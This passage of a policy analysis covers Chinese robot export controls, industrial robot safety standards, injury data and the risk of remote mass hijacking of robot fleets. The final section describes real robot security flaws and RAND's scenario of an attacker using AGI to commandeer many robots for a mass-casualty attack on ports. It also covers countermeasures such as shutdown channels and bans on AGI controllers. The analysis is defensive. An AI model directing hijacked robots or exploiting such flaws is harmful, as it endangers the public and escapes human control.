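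The list does not name trained robot control models. The announcement lists the system that trains a model, as well as control and decision-making technology, but it does not specify whether trained model weights belong in either category. Officials could probably fit a model made for humanoids into one of the existing categories. A general model trained mostly on fixed arms and wheeled robots would be harder to fit, because it is not specific to legged robots.

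The announcement exempts motion and task control technology used for basic research but has no similar note for the other nine technologies. This is odd because, according to Mondaq's analysis of the 2025 rare-earth rules, China's dual-use list already exempts technology that is in the public domain, used in basic scientific research or needed for an ordinary patent application. Either the note on motion control is redundant, or basic research on hands and sensors gets less protection than the general exemption suggests. A Chinese laboratory would therefore be wise to ask whether it needs a licence before sharing a new hand design with a foreign partner.

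"Export" also has a broad meaning for technology. In the rare-earth rules, the ministry treated licensing, joint research, teaching, exhibitions and employment as ways of exporting know-how. China's controls also apply when someone inside the country passes technology to a foreigner. 易 reports that Unitree, Agibot and LimX Dynamics are expanding abroad through open development platforms, software licences and joint research, all of which will now need closer legal review.

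### Older control lists and the chip rules

Western countries controlled some robots long before 2026, but for much narrower reasons. About forty states coordinate controls on dual-use goods through the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its control list has an entry for robots (2.B.7), which the United States and the European Union reproduce in their own lists. The 2024 edition of the entry covers robots specially designed for places with explosive munitions, robots that can withstand more than 5,000 grays of radiation (about a thousand times a dose that could kill a person), and robots designed to work at altitudes above 30,000 metres. Separate entries cover certain underwater robots and robots designed for military use.

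These entries cover robots for bomb factories, nuclear plants and high-altitude craft. They contain no test for legs, speed, range or how well a robot interprets its surroundings. They define a robot as a programmable mechanism for handling materials, parts or tools, so a robot dog without an arm may not count as one. An ordinary warehouse humanoid does count, but it meets none of the three conditions. The Chinese announcement therefore controls machines that the older multilateral entry was not written to cover.

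Some American analysts wanted wider controls. In testimony to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Cheung (2025) urged limits on China's access to AI chips, robot actuators and navigation sensors, arguing that Chinese companies still depended on foreign suppliers for the best actuators and processors. Less than two years later, China restricted actuators itself. The price gap suggests that an American control on ordinary joints would achieve little, although one on the most precise joints might still hurt.

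The United States is in a stronger position on chips. China Brief's *New Gains in PRC Robotics Software & Hardware* found in October 2025 that Chinese humanoid makers relied substantially on foreign cloud services and on the hardware and software that Nvidia sells for robots and other physical machines. But the United States designed its chip controls for data centres. The Commerce Department's rule of October 2023 scores a chip by multiplying its speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in the numbers it processes. Exporting a chip that scores 4,800 or more to China requires a licence. Less powerful chips may need one too, but only if their maker designs or markets them for data centres.

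Nvidia's Jetson Thor, a computer for humanoids that went on sale in 2025, falls just below this limit. Nvidia advertises 2,070 trillion four-bit operations per second, assuming the chip can skip many zeros in its calculations. The rule excludes the gain from skipping zeros, so the speed used for the score is half that, or 1,035 trillion. Multiplying by four bits gives a score of about 4,140. Under the 2023 thresholds, a robot maker in Hangzhou could therefore buy one of the most powerful robot computers available, while a data-centre chip with the same score might need a licence.

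The controls have more effect on training, because developers need many data-centre chips to train a large control model. The Straits Times reports that the United States also restricted Chinese companies' remote access to Nvidia's advanced chips and servers in November 2026. These rules could slow the next generation of models without affecting those already running on robots. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because robot developers also lack data, and a company with only a few thousand hours of recordings may not need the largest cluster of chips.

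### How well each item can be controlled

A heavy robot is the easiest item to control. It travels as freight under its own customs code, and an inspector can weigh it. Its buyers also usually want spare parts and technical support for years, which gives the maker a reason to stay within the law. But some thresholds depend on software. A manufacturer could sell a robot dog with its speed limited to 19 km/h and lift the limit with an update after delivery. The announcement gives customs some defence against this, because exporters of goods close to a threshold must declare the exact figures, and officers can hold the shipment while they ask questions.

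A joint just above both numerical thresholds weighs about 2 kg and would fit in hand luggage. An inspector can measure its torque on a test bench, but the rule covers only joints designed for controlled robots, and a test cannot show what a joint was designed for. A supplier could describe the same unit as a part for a humanoid or a factory arm, and disproving that description would require drawings, emails or sales records.

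A chip is even smaller, but very few companies can design and manufacture the most advanced ones. A government with authority over those companies can block the first sale. It has much less control after that, because robot computers are ordinary commercial products that dealers can resell in small numbers, and a computer for a delivery robot looks the same as one for a military robot.

A downloadable control model is the hardest item to restrict, because it doesn't pass through customs and every copy works as well as the original. OpenVLA, a robot control model that university researchers and their partners published in 2024, has about seven billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At two bytes each, they take up about 14 gigabytes, which anyone with a 100-megabit-per-second connection can download in about 20 minutes.

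Governments can still pressure the people who hold unpublished models. Soha's *Trung Quốc bất ngờ 'giữ nghề'* reports that a Chinese rule in force since September lets the authorities stop people from leaving the country if they break technology export controls. An engineer who wants to keep travelling therefore has a good reason not to send a model abroad. Such a threat works best against employees of large companies, whom the authorities can identify, and hardly works against someone who has already left.

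Open publication removes most of this control. China's list exempts technology that is already in the public domain, and no government could realistically recall the copies. But the rule could reduce future publication. In the 2025 rare-earth rules, the ministry threatened penalties for anyone who published controlled technology without permission. The robot announcement contains no such warning, but a cautious company might still ask for a licence before releasing a new model for humanoids.

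Engineers usually have to adapt a published model to a particular robot's body and sensors with recordings from that robot, and the developer can keep later versions private. Export licences are therefore more likely to slow the spread of unpublished data and training methods than the spread of models in general. Licences are hard to use to slow AI progress, because officials can most easily stop heavy robot dogs, which contribute to better control models mainly by recording data, and are least able to stop the models themselves.

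### Military risk or bargaining power

The ministry stated a concern about reconnaissance and bomb disposal. Zhou Mi, a researcher at an institute under the ministry, added in Global Times that such robots could appear in regional armed conflicts. The hardware thresholds fit this military explanation well, because range, a satellite link and the ability to work in extreme cold are things an army scouting robot needs and a museum lobby robot doesn't.

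Concern about reconnaissance explains the exemption for humanoids less well. AP attributes the exemption to their limited military potential and quotes the analyst Rui Ma of Tech Buzz China, who considers quadrupeds and wheel-legged robots better at moving outdoors. But Reuters reported in September that China's defence industry was accelerating research into military humanoids that can climb and handle objects. The software and technology entries are also hard to explain by reconnaissance alone, since they cover simulators for dancing humanoids as well as for robot scouts.

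Many observers see bargaining power as another motive. Reuters suggests the controls could signal that China intends to exploit its near-monopoly in many robot supply chains, and The Straits Times calls them a "tit-for-tat" answer to the American bar. Jacob Feldgoise, an analyst at Georgetown University, sees a wider pattern of Beijing systematically identifying and controlling technologies in which Chinese companies play a key role. The timing gives these readings some support, since the rule takes effect on 29 December and the trade truce between the two countries runs only through January.

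The evidence for retaliation is circumstantial, however. Beijing has not linked the licences to the American measures. It gave advance notice to the governments with which it holds export control talks, and it promised to approve applications that meet the rules. The joint entry also appears to spare parts designed for humanoids, which would be a strange choice if Beijing wanted to hurt American humanoid companies immediately. The rule makes more sense as preparation, because Beijing now has a list, a licensing office and customs procedures, and it can add humanoid joints later if negotiations go badly.

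This kind of pressure is also risky for China. 易 points out that Boston Dynamics and the Swiss company ANYbotics could win customers if Chinese deliveries slow or buyers begin to doubt the supply of spare parts. The ministry's decisions in 2026 and 2027 will show which motive matters more. The military explanation will look sound if the ministry refuses sales to foreign armies and promptly approves those to power companies and fire services. If civilian orders from American companies stall whenever trade talks do, the ministry is using the licences as leverage.

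## Deployment rules and their effect on injuries

Deployment rules directly address how quickly a robot stops when a person steps in front of it, which neither the American ban nor the Chinese licensing rule requires anyone to test. Most of these rules come from factories, where engineers have spent decades working out how to protect people from machines that can break bones.

### Fences, distances and contact limits

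The oldest way to protect workers from a robot is a fence with a switch that stops the robot when someone opens the gate. Where workers often need to reach in, a light curtain (a row of light beams across an opening) can replace the gate. US rules generally require maintenance workers to disconnect the power and lock it off before they go inside the fence, because a colleague could otherwise restart the robot while they are inside.

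The main international standard for factory robots, ISO 10218, is voluntary unless a law or contract makes it binding. Its second part, which ISO (2025) revised in February, covers guards, stopping and work beside people. ISO avoids the term "collaborative robot" there because only a particular use of a robot can be safe for people nearby. For example, an arm carrying a hot metal bolt is more dangerous than the same arm carrying a box of tissues. This is a good reason to regulate how people use robots as well as how companies build them.

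The 2025 edition also absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an older specification on robot work without fences (Hartmann, Hamříková et al., *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, 2026). The specification offers two main methods. Speed and separation monitoring uses sensors to track people, and the robot slows or stops before anyone can reach it. Power and force limiting allows contact but keeps the force too low to injure. In practice, both methods cap the robot's speed, according to *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025).

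### A separation distance, step by step

For separation monitoring, engineers calculate how far a person and a robot can travel toward each other before the robot comes to rest:

required separation = person's speed × (reaction time + stopping time) + robot's speed × reaction time + robot's stopping distance + margins

The margins allow for sensor errors and for how far a hand can reach in before a sensor detects it. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) takes the same terms from ISO/TS 15066. Hartmann and colleagues report that these formulas are now in Annex L of ISO 10218-2, which is mandatory for anyone claiming to follow the standard.

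Suppose a person walks toward a robot at 1.6 metres per second, the walking speed used in the standard ISO 13855. The robot approaches at 1 metre per second, takes 0.1 seconds to react and 0.4 seconds to brake, and travels 0.2 metres while braking.

- The person covers 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.8 metres.
- The robot covers 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 metres before it starts to brake.
- It covers another 0.2 metres while braking.

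The total is 1.1 metres before margins. The virtual-model study used margins of 0.12 metres for a small arm with sensors fine enough to detect a hand, which would bring the total to 1.22 metres. Coarser sensors would need larger margins.

The person's walking accounts for nearly three quarters of the 1.1 metres, so a speed limit on the robot helps mainly by shortening the time it needs to stop. If the same robot moved at 0.5 metres per second and braked equally hard, it would stop in 0.2 seconds and the required separation would fall to 0.58 metres.

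The calculation holds only while the robot's brakes and sensors perform as assumed. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) works through a case that appears to use the same two speeds, with a required separation of about 1.9 metres. The robot then takes 60 milliseconds longer to react, its braking weakens to 1.2 metres per second squared, and its sensor uncertainty grows by 10 centimetres. The required separation rises to about 2.86 metres, with the weaker braking responsible for 0.7 metres of the increase. A robot that still kept 2 metres away would be 86 centimetres too close. Heavy loads, worn parts and dirty sensors can cause such changes, so an inspection at installation cannot guarantee that the robot will be safe a year later.

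Contact limits are harder for heavy robots to meet. ISO/TS 15066 allowed a brief force of 280 newtons on the chest, which it treated as a spring with a stiffness of 25,000 newtons per metre. These figures imply a limit of about 1.6 joules of transferred energy. If a 35 kg humanoid, about the weight of Unitree's G1, walked into someone as one rigid block, it would exceed that limit at speeds above about 0.4 metres per second, a quarter of normal walking speed. A real robot would flex, which would reduce the force, but the estimate shows why force limiting suits a light arm better than a walking machine.

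### Robots that fall when the power goes off

All these methods work only if a robot is harmless once it stops. This is usually true of a fixed arm or a wheeled cart, and the simplest way to stop one is to cut its power. A walking humanoid needs power to stay upright, so it falls if the power is cut. If the centre of mass of a 35 kg humanoid drops by half a metre, the fall releases about 170 joules, more than a hundred times the chest limit, though not all of that energy would go into a person underneath.

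In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "fail-passive gap". The Siemens team put a Unitree G1 in a 3 by 1.5 metre space, where it moved a one-inch cube between stations along a conveyor. A light curtain guarded the open side. When someone broke the beam, a safety controller sent a wireless stop command to the robot, whose software had to bring it to a balanced standstill. The robot could not move again until a person reset the system.

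Engineers can certify the part of this chain outside the robot. In a Siemens reference design for an ordinary machine's emergency stop, the stages that register the pressed button and order the stop are expected to fail dangerously about six times per billion hours. In the last stage, a pair of switches cuts the power. The G1 has to rely on its balancing software instead, and nobody has established how often that software fails dangerously. The robot's onboard computer is not safety-rated either. A software crash could therefore make the robot dangerous and, at the same time, prevent it from stopping safely.

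A humanoid in mid-step can also take longer to stop, because it may have to put its other foot down before it can stand still. If that raised the stopping time in the earlier example from 0.4 to 1.2 seconds, the person alone would cover 2.08 metres instead of 0.8. Some researchers train a second AI model to predict whether a robot can still stop safely, but Ding and colleagues note that the resulting probability is not the guarantee that certification requires.

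They tentatively compare the G1's stop to "Category 1" in machinery standards, a controlled stop with the power left on until the machine is at rest. But a Category 1 stop then cuts the power, and an emergency stop must either do the same or cut the power immediately. A humanoid might comply by kneeling or lying down before it switches off, but that would take longer, and people would have to stay clear in the meantime.

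No finished standard covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced. According to a proposal published by BSI, the British standards body, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes self-balancing machines, and the standard for service robots excludes industrial sites. The proposal led to ISO 25785-1, which will cover these robots. In mid-2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft at stage 30.20, meaning that consultation within the committee had begun. The draft still had to go through a wider enquiry and an approval stage. A second part, on installing such robots in a workplace, will follow.

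Even when finished, the standard will apply only in workplaces closed to the public, so it will not cover the humanoids now going to theme parks, shops and reception desks. These are the humanoids most likely to meet children, and they have the least specific standards. Robots that serve the public come under the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, which dates from 2014. Perlo and colleagues cite a 2025 edition, but a standards catalogue still listed the revision, ISO's *Robotics* (2024), as unpublished in spring 2026.

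### Rules with legal force

The European Union's Machinery Regulation will apply generally from 20 January 2027, according to Shaoshan Liu (2026) in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*. Strictly, it regulates the sale of new machines rather than their deployment, but its safety requirements are the same for Chinese, American and German robots. Perlo and colleagues highlight a requirement that a machine not act beyond its defined task and movement space. Manufacturers may assess compliance themselves for most machines, but an independent body must assess those whose safety functions rely on machine learning that keeps changing the machine's behaviour.

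The regulation also requires manufacturers to keep data on safety-related decisions for a year. The EU's AI Act sets a minimum of six months for high-risk systems. A company could satisfy both rules by keeping its records for a year, though Perlo and colleagues see the rules as contradictory.

Driverless cars show what a deployment permit can do. California's Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. In August 2023, after a car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, collided with a fire engine, the department asked the company to halve its San Francisco fleet. Cruise agreed to run at most 50 driverless cars by day and 150 by night.

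On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car struck her and stopped, then dragged her about 6 metres while trying to pull over. On 24 October the California Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a safety driver. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information.

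Unlike an import ban, the suspension applied to cars already on the road. It took effect 22 days after the crash because the department already had a permit it could withdraw. The crash also shows why "stop" needs a careful definition. The factory rule against automatic restart, which Ding and colleagues followed, would have kept the car still, but a car that waits on a city street for a person to reset it may block an ambulance.

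China has so far relied on broader principles. On 30 November, the day of the export announcement, its science ministry issued ethics guidelines for research and development of intelligent robots. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should build in ways for people to take control of a robot and to suspend, adjust or end its operation. According to Global Times' *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation*, developers of highly autonomous robots must also specify the points at which a person has to confirm an action.

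IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* reports that China's ethics guidelines for intelligent robots require developers to repeat the risk assessment after a major technical update, an increase in autonomy or a change of use. This is the most useful provision for preventing injuries, because a new control model can change how a robot moves around people even if its hardware stays the same, and a one-time certificate would not cover that change. But the guidelines concern development, and press reports of them mention no speed limit, separation distance or permit for operators. The duty to end a robot's operation "when necessary" also doesn't specify how to stop a walking robot without making it fall.

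Two days later, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory ethics standard for humanoids. Much of it concerns privacy and emotional dependence, according to Global Times' *China’s MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026). It would also require each robot to have a unique, tamper-proof identifier, which could help investigators link an accident to a specific machine and its software. The ministry's technical committee had already released a national plan for humanoid standards. Xinhua's *China releases national standard system for humanoid robotics and embodied AI* (2026) lists safety and ethics as one of its six parts.

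### Proposals for certification and reporting

Perlo and colleagues argue that existing law leaves large gaps for robots that combine mobility with general AI models. Unlike a driverless car, which stays mostly on roads, a humanoid may move between a shop, a street and a bedroom, and no established process certifies it for all of these places. They doubt that laboratories now testing locks and materials could evaluate such a machine. They also find few reliable benchmarks for robot safety and no clear account of who should monitor a robot after its sale.

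One paper proposes that national bodies require safety tests before public use, with stricter tests for riskier uses, so a driverless limousine would face a tougher examination than a toy. Each system would have a document describing its training, its test results and the places where it is meant to operate, and governments could forbid its use anywhere else. Robots would also carry a recorder that saves sensor data from the minutes before an accident, though the paper acknowledges that these recorders would give data thieves a new target. On liability, it cites Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, under which a company takes legal responsibility in place of the driver.

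Perlo and colleagues consider the objection that buyers may reward safe products without regulation, and reply that the profit from selling robots quickly may push companies to neglect safety. Injury rates are also hard to measure because injuries are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a robot injures fewer than 2 people per 100,000 hours, a manufacturer would need about 150,000 hours without an injury, or 75 robots working full time for a year. A certificate issued before sale can confirm that a robot stops within a stated distance, but the injury rate becomes known only once the robot is in use.

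Liu, who directs embodied AI research at an institute in Shenzhen, starts from that lack of information. He defines governance lag as the delay, and the mismatch in capability, between a measurable change in deployment and an institutional response that can deal with its consequences. Ending the lag takes a new enforceable duty or a formal review, not just a public statement. He considers the lag more basic than any single harm because governments cannot reduce harms they don't see.

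Liu's main concern is jobs, but his remedy would also help with injuries. He wants large operators to report where their robots work, what they do and for how many hours, and his proposed warehouse pilot would add safety incidents to those reports. Calculating an injury rate requires both hours and incidents. His sample trigger for a review is a rise of more than 20% in robot hours within a year while worker hours on the same tasks fall by more than 10%. Liu presents these thresholds as illustrations, and neither depends on injuries, though a regulator could add one that does.

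Liu goes further than his evidence when he calls governance lag the "biggest risk". He concedes that general-purpose robots are still mostly in research, pilots or early sales, and that certification and installation costs may slow their spread. If so, governments have some time to set up reporting before the robots become widespread, and doing so while fleets are small would be much cheaper.

### What the injury studies found

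Deaths from robots at work are rare. Layne (2023), in *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, searched a federal census of fatal injuries for keywords and found 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years. Stationary robots accounted for 83% of them. In 78% of the deaths, a robot moving under its own power struck the victim, often during maintenance. This pattern supports using guards and locked power switches, but the study doesn't show how much they help, because it had no count of robot-hours and no comparison group, and a keyword search can miss cases.

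In *Industrial Robots, Workers' Safety, and Health*, Gihleb, Giuntella and colleagues (2022) compared US local labour markets whose mix of industries made them more or less exposed to industrial robots. An increase of one standard deviation in exposure was associated with about 1.2 fewer injuries a year per 100 workers, or 0.6 fewer per 100,000 working hours if each worker works 2,000 hours a year. German data that followed individual workers showed a similar fall in physically demanding work and disability. The likely reason is that robots took over some of the heaviest and most dangerous tasks.

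The same study found more deaths related to drugs or alcohol, and more mental health problems, in American areas with greater exposure to robots. The injury result is evidence against the assumption that fewer robots mean fewer injuries. But most of the machines were conventional industrial robots, so it does not show that a humanoid in a shop is safe.

*Lucy and the Chocolate Factory* (Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran, 2025) compared Amazon fulfilment centres with and without robots, using the injury records that employers file with the federal safety agency. Robotic centres had 40% fewer severe injuries but 77% more non-severe ones. Robots that bring shelves to workers spare them a lot of walking, but the workers may then repeat the same reach faster and for longer.

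Minor injuries are more common than severe ones, so total injuries can rise even as severe ones fall. In a hypothetical warehouse with 10 severe and 40 minor injuries, these percentages would result in 6 severe and about 71 minor, raising the total from 50 to about 77. An earlier investigation by the news organisation Reveal found that serious injury rates between 2016 and 2019 were about 50% higher in Amazon's robotic warehouses than in its other warehouses. Reveal compared raw rates and counted restricted duty as serious, which may explain part of the disagreement. A fence would not prevent a strained shoulder, but limits on work pace might. California has restricted warehouse quotas since 2022.

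The best data are on driverless cars, because US regulators require companies to report crashes and some companies publish their mileage. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles*, compared Alphabet's Waymo robotaxis with human drivers on similar roads in the same cities. Per mile, Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections and 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries, though these are so rare that the estimate has a wide margin of error.

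Waymo employees wrote the study using the company's mileage data, but it appeared in a peer-reviewed journal and the crash reports are public. The study's main limitation is that 56.7 million miles are too few to compare deaths. American roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles, so human drivers would probably have had no more than one fatal crash over that distance.

*A Matched Case-Control Analysis of Autonomous vs Human-Driven Vehicle Accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024), by researchers who do not work for a robotaxi company, compared about 2,100 crashes of automated or partly automated vehicles with 35,113 crashes of human-driven ones. Automated driving systems did better in most situations, but their odds of a crash were 5.25 times as high as those of human-driven vehicles at dawn or dusk and almost twice as high in turns. Because the study started from crashes rather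 than miles driven, it is more useful for finding weak spots than for judging overall safety. Regulators could use such findings to restrict hours or routes before suspending a whole fleet.

Nothing similar exists for humanoids. Public knowledge of accidents comes mainly from videos and lawsuits, which give examples of what can go wrong but no way to estimate how often it does. In one video from 2025, a Unitree humanoid lurches toward spectators at a Chinese festival, and in another, a humanoid hanging from a frame thrashes while people back away. In November 2025, a former head of product safety at the American company Figure alleged in a lawsuit that its robots were strong enough to fracture a skull, and that one had cut a gash in a steel refrigerator door during a malfunction. Figure rejected his account.

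Exposure data are also missing. Liu found in 2026 that no widely adopted public system tracks where such robots work or for how long, and shipment figures are a poor substitute. If the 38,000 humanoids shipped in the first nine months of 2026 ran for 100 hours each, ten injuries would mean a rate of about 0.26 per 100,000 hours, but at 1,000 hours each the rate would be 0.026. Nobody outside the companies knows which figure for hours is closer, or whether the number of injuries is close to ten.

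### When fewer robots mean more injuries

When a rule prevents the use of robots, someone or something else usually does the work. The effect on injuries therefore depends on a difference between two rates:

injuries avoided = hours of robot use prevented × (injury rate with the robot − injury rate of what replaces it)

In a hypothetical case, robots cause 2 injuries per 100,000 hours and people doing the same work by hand suffer 3. A rule that prevents a million robot-hours then avoids 20 robot injuries but leads to 30 injuries from manual work, a net increase of 10. These rates are not absurdly high. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 2.4 injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in private industry in 2023, or 1.2 per 100,000 hours.

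A comparison of injury rates for robots and people has to cover the same amount of work. If robots were half as efficient as people, as in the estimate for Chinese factories that MERICS cites, people would need 500,000 hours to replace a million robot-hours. They would suffer 15 injuries instead of 30, and the rule would avoid 5 injuries. A fast robot can cause more injuries per hour than a slow one but fewer per box moved, so regulators should check both measures. They should also count severe injuries separately, since the Amazon figures show that severe and less severe injuries can move in opposite directions.

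Some deployment rules avoid this trade-off because they lower the robot's injury rate without taking much work away from it. For industrial arms, the case is strongest for guards and locked power switches, because they work simply and address the way most of the people in Layne's study died. For robots that share space with people, enforced separation distances have a sound engineering basis, as long as someone keeps checking the brakes and sensors. Walking humanoids need a wider gap, greater than the distance they could fall or stumble, until someone can certify how they stop. This may rule out some shop and theme-park uses for now. Mandatory certification is also reasonable for these humanoids, but no study has yet measured its effect on injuries.

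Permits that require reporting and allow suspension are better supported by experience, though only with cars. They let a regulator restrict a dangerous operator while a safer one continues, as when California suspended Cruise without stopping Waymo. If Waymo's published comparison with human drivers is right, a ban on all driverless cars would probably have increased injuries wherever human drivers replaced them.

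A rule based on country of origin can affect injuries only if it changes how safe the robots in use are or how much people use them. The US import bar could do both. Suppose it prevents a million hours of work by new imported robots with an injury rate of 2 per 100,000 hours. American robots take over 600,000 of those hours, and people take over the other 400,000 with an injury rate of 3. If the American robots are as safe as the imports, the bar adds 4 injuries. If their rate is 1, the bar prevents 6 injuries in workplaces where American robots replace the imports and adds 4 where people do the work instead, for a net reduction of 2.

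No public data compare the injury rates of robots by country of manufacture, so nobody can say which case is closer to the truth. A government that believed imported robots were more likely to hurt people could test their stopping distances and falls, and apply the same tests to American robots.

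## Remote hijacking of many robots at once

Injuries per robot-hour is a good measure of accidents because most accidents involve only one robot. Suppose each of 5,000 robots has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a dangerous malfunction on any day, independently of the others. One robot will malfunction about every 20 days, and two will malfunction on the same day about once every two years.

Now suppose that the robots never malfunction on their own, but share a security flaw that gives an attacker a 1 in 100,000 chance each day of taking over the whole fleet. The long-run average is still one dangerous robot per 20 days. But the fleet would run for an average of 274 years without trouble, and then 5,000 robots would become dangerous at once. A regulator who tracked only the injury rate would see a perfect record until that day. The attack would also overwhelm ambulance services and repair crews,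 which plan for a few failures at a time.

### Shared flaws and shared channels

If all robots of a given model share a flaw, the same attack works on every one of them. An attacker can also use a shared channel, such as a server, to reach every robot connected to it from one place.

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, an engineer who was using AI to build his own remote-control app, found that he could control about 6,700 DJI robot vacuums around the world. DJI, a Chinese company, had been selling vacuums for only a few months. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* (2026) attributes the problem to poor access controls on DJI's servers. Azdoufal told the company, which sent out fixes. This appears to be the household-robot incident that American officials cited when they barred foreign robots.

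The Unitree robots shared a flaw, but an attacker had to be within Bluetooth range to exploit it. The security company Alias Robotics reported in *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) that all units of several Unitree models contained the same secret keys. Unitree has reportedly shipped more than 37,000 legged robots, according to the investment firm Activant Capital, but the limited range meant that nobody could have reached all of them from one place. A hijacked robot could pass the attack to others nearby, which matters most in a warehouse or a laboratory with many robots in one room. The evidence for such spreading is thin. Another researcher, Olivier Laflamme, disclosed similar flaws in the G1 in August 2026, but he had tested the spread on only two robots, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026).

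A central server also helps defenders. A researcher found that one Shark robot vacuum could be made to command others. The manufacturer, SharkNinja, fixed the fault on its cloud service, so owners did not have to install anything. TechRadar's *Vulnerable robot controllers could threaten worker safety* (2026) describes a critical flaw in the software of Universal Robots, a Danish maker of factory arms. The company released a patch, but it protects a robot only after the factory installs it.

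Many robot flaws remain unfixed. A group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference launched a public database in December 2026 with 255 records of flaws specific to robots. Attackers could exploit 167 of them over a network without logging in, and the group could confirm a fix for only 127. The database contains only what researchers have found and published, so it probably overrepresents robots that are cheap to buy and study. AI may also help attackers find flaws faster in future. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that the AI company Anthropic showed its Claude models could find 11 of 21 known software bugs without hints. Defenders can use the same tools, but the resulting patches help only if they can be installed on the robots.

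### RAND's scenario

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at the American non-profit research organisation RAND, describes how a mass hijacking could become a national catastrophe. It warns that millions of robots may be "a software update away" from hostile control. The scenario assumes that someone eventually builds artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can perform any intellectual task a person can, and that companies and households have by then bought large numbers of mobile robots for ordinary reasons. An attacker uses AGI to find a flaw common to many of the robots and sends them instructions, which they carry out intelligently.

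The last step is why AGI matters so much to the scenario. One person who controls 6,700 vacuums cannot steer them all, but would not need to if each robot could work out for itself how to follow an order. Vermeer and colleagues compare such a robot to a disloyal employee because it is already inside the building when it turns hostile.

Their table of possible effects combines the kind of attacker with the severity of the harm. In summary:

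| Attacker | Intimidation | Violence | Considerable damage | Catastrophic damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Stalking and extortion | Occasional assaults | A mass-casualty event | None listed |
| Organised groups | Threats against opponents | A series of assaults | A terror campaign | Several mass-casualty events |
| Hostile states | Threats against leaders and their families | A continuing campaign | An insurgency using robots | General warfare |

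The table's entries are judgements, and it assigns no probabilities. The empty cell for individuals is questionable because Azdoufal had no organisation behind him, and the number of robots he could reach depended on DJI's servers. If AGI did the planning too, the size of the attacker's group would matter even less.

The paper's main example of a catastrophe is an attack on the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. Robots, driverless vehicles and drones carry explosives to hundreds of oil and gas tanks, while other vehicles block the highways and locomotives block the railway. The attack endangers a million people nearby and disrupts a third of the country's container shipping capacity. Repairs are slow because robots have replaced many of the people who knew how to do the work.

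The attackers would still need a large supply of explosives, which they could not get by hacking robots. The FCC's robot listing also does not cover most of the machines in this example, because its definition (reproduced by Mondaq) excludes road vehicles, drones and trains. Separate American rules restrict foreign drones and cars with Chinese or Russian links, but an import ban on humanoids and robot dogs would remove only a small part of this attack.

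### RAND's pyramid and sample policies

Vermeer and colleagues arrange their remedies as a pyramid. The base is safe design, which means that a robot should work safely around people and that, if it malfunctions, its software should guide it to a place where it can wait for collection. The middle layer is security against both hacking and physical tampering. The top layer is law and incentives, including liability, mandatory standards and bans.

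The paper also offers nine sample policies. Two of them would bar AGI from running a robot's controller, and from writing or installing one without human authorisation. Narrower AI would handle navigation and routine tasks instead. Another would limit a robot's speed, range of motion and torque where its job allows.

Three policies concern communication with the robot's controllers. Robots would accept wireless signals only from authorised sources, take software updates only while parked and wired to an authorised charging station, and give authorised people an encrypted link for taking control. The other three would require robots to obey keep-away signals around places such as refineries, shut down safely on a wireless command, and broadcast their location and status.

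Some of these policies work against each other. Every compulsory receiver gives all robots a shared channel, so anyone who stole the credentials for the shutdown signal could stop every robot in a city. Wired updates would not block a malicious update sent from the manufacturer's own server, because the charging station would pass it on. But robots would receive it only as each one came in to charge, which could give engineers several hours to notice the problem.

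The paper proposes restrictions that depend on both what a robot can do and where it works. A robot vacuum would need little regulation in a home or office and more on a military base, and it would be banned from the Oval Office. The paper applies a principle from computer security called least functionality, under which a machine has only the features its task requires. A robot that only cleans floors doesn't need hands, and leaving them out limits what a hacker can do with it. The paper extends this principle by suggesting that robots combining high mobility, skilled hands and enough onboard computing for AGI may need to be banned from sensitive places. It also proposes banning armed, AGI-enabled general-purpose robots from all civilian use.

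Limiting a robot's onboard computing would achieve little if a powerful model in a data centre could still control the robot. The robot's network connection would also need limits.

Vermeer and colleagues do not expect broad bans to work well. Governments and companies would first have to agree that a ban is worth its economic cost. Inspectors would then have to check a very large number of robots, and a manufacturer could design a machine that meets the letter of the rule while defeating its purpose. Their main finding is therefore that there are few if any comprehensive "no regrets" options for restricting combinations of capabilities, meaning options worth adopting however the technology develops. Skilled hands and free movement make a robot useful to both its owner and a hijacker, so removing them always makes the robot less useful to its owner too.

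The finding applies to limits on what robots can do, not to cheap security measures that take nothing useful away from the owner, such as giving each robot its own secret key. The paper also argues that governments are unlikely to regret building the necessary institutions early, while designs are still easy to change.

### Four factors and the measures that change them

The harm from a successful hijacking can be written as a product:

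harm = robots in use × share reachable through one channel × harm per hijacked robot-hour × hours until stopped

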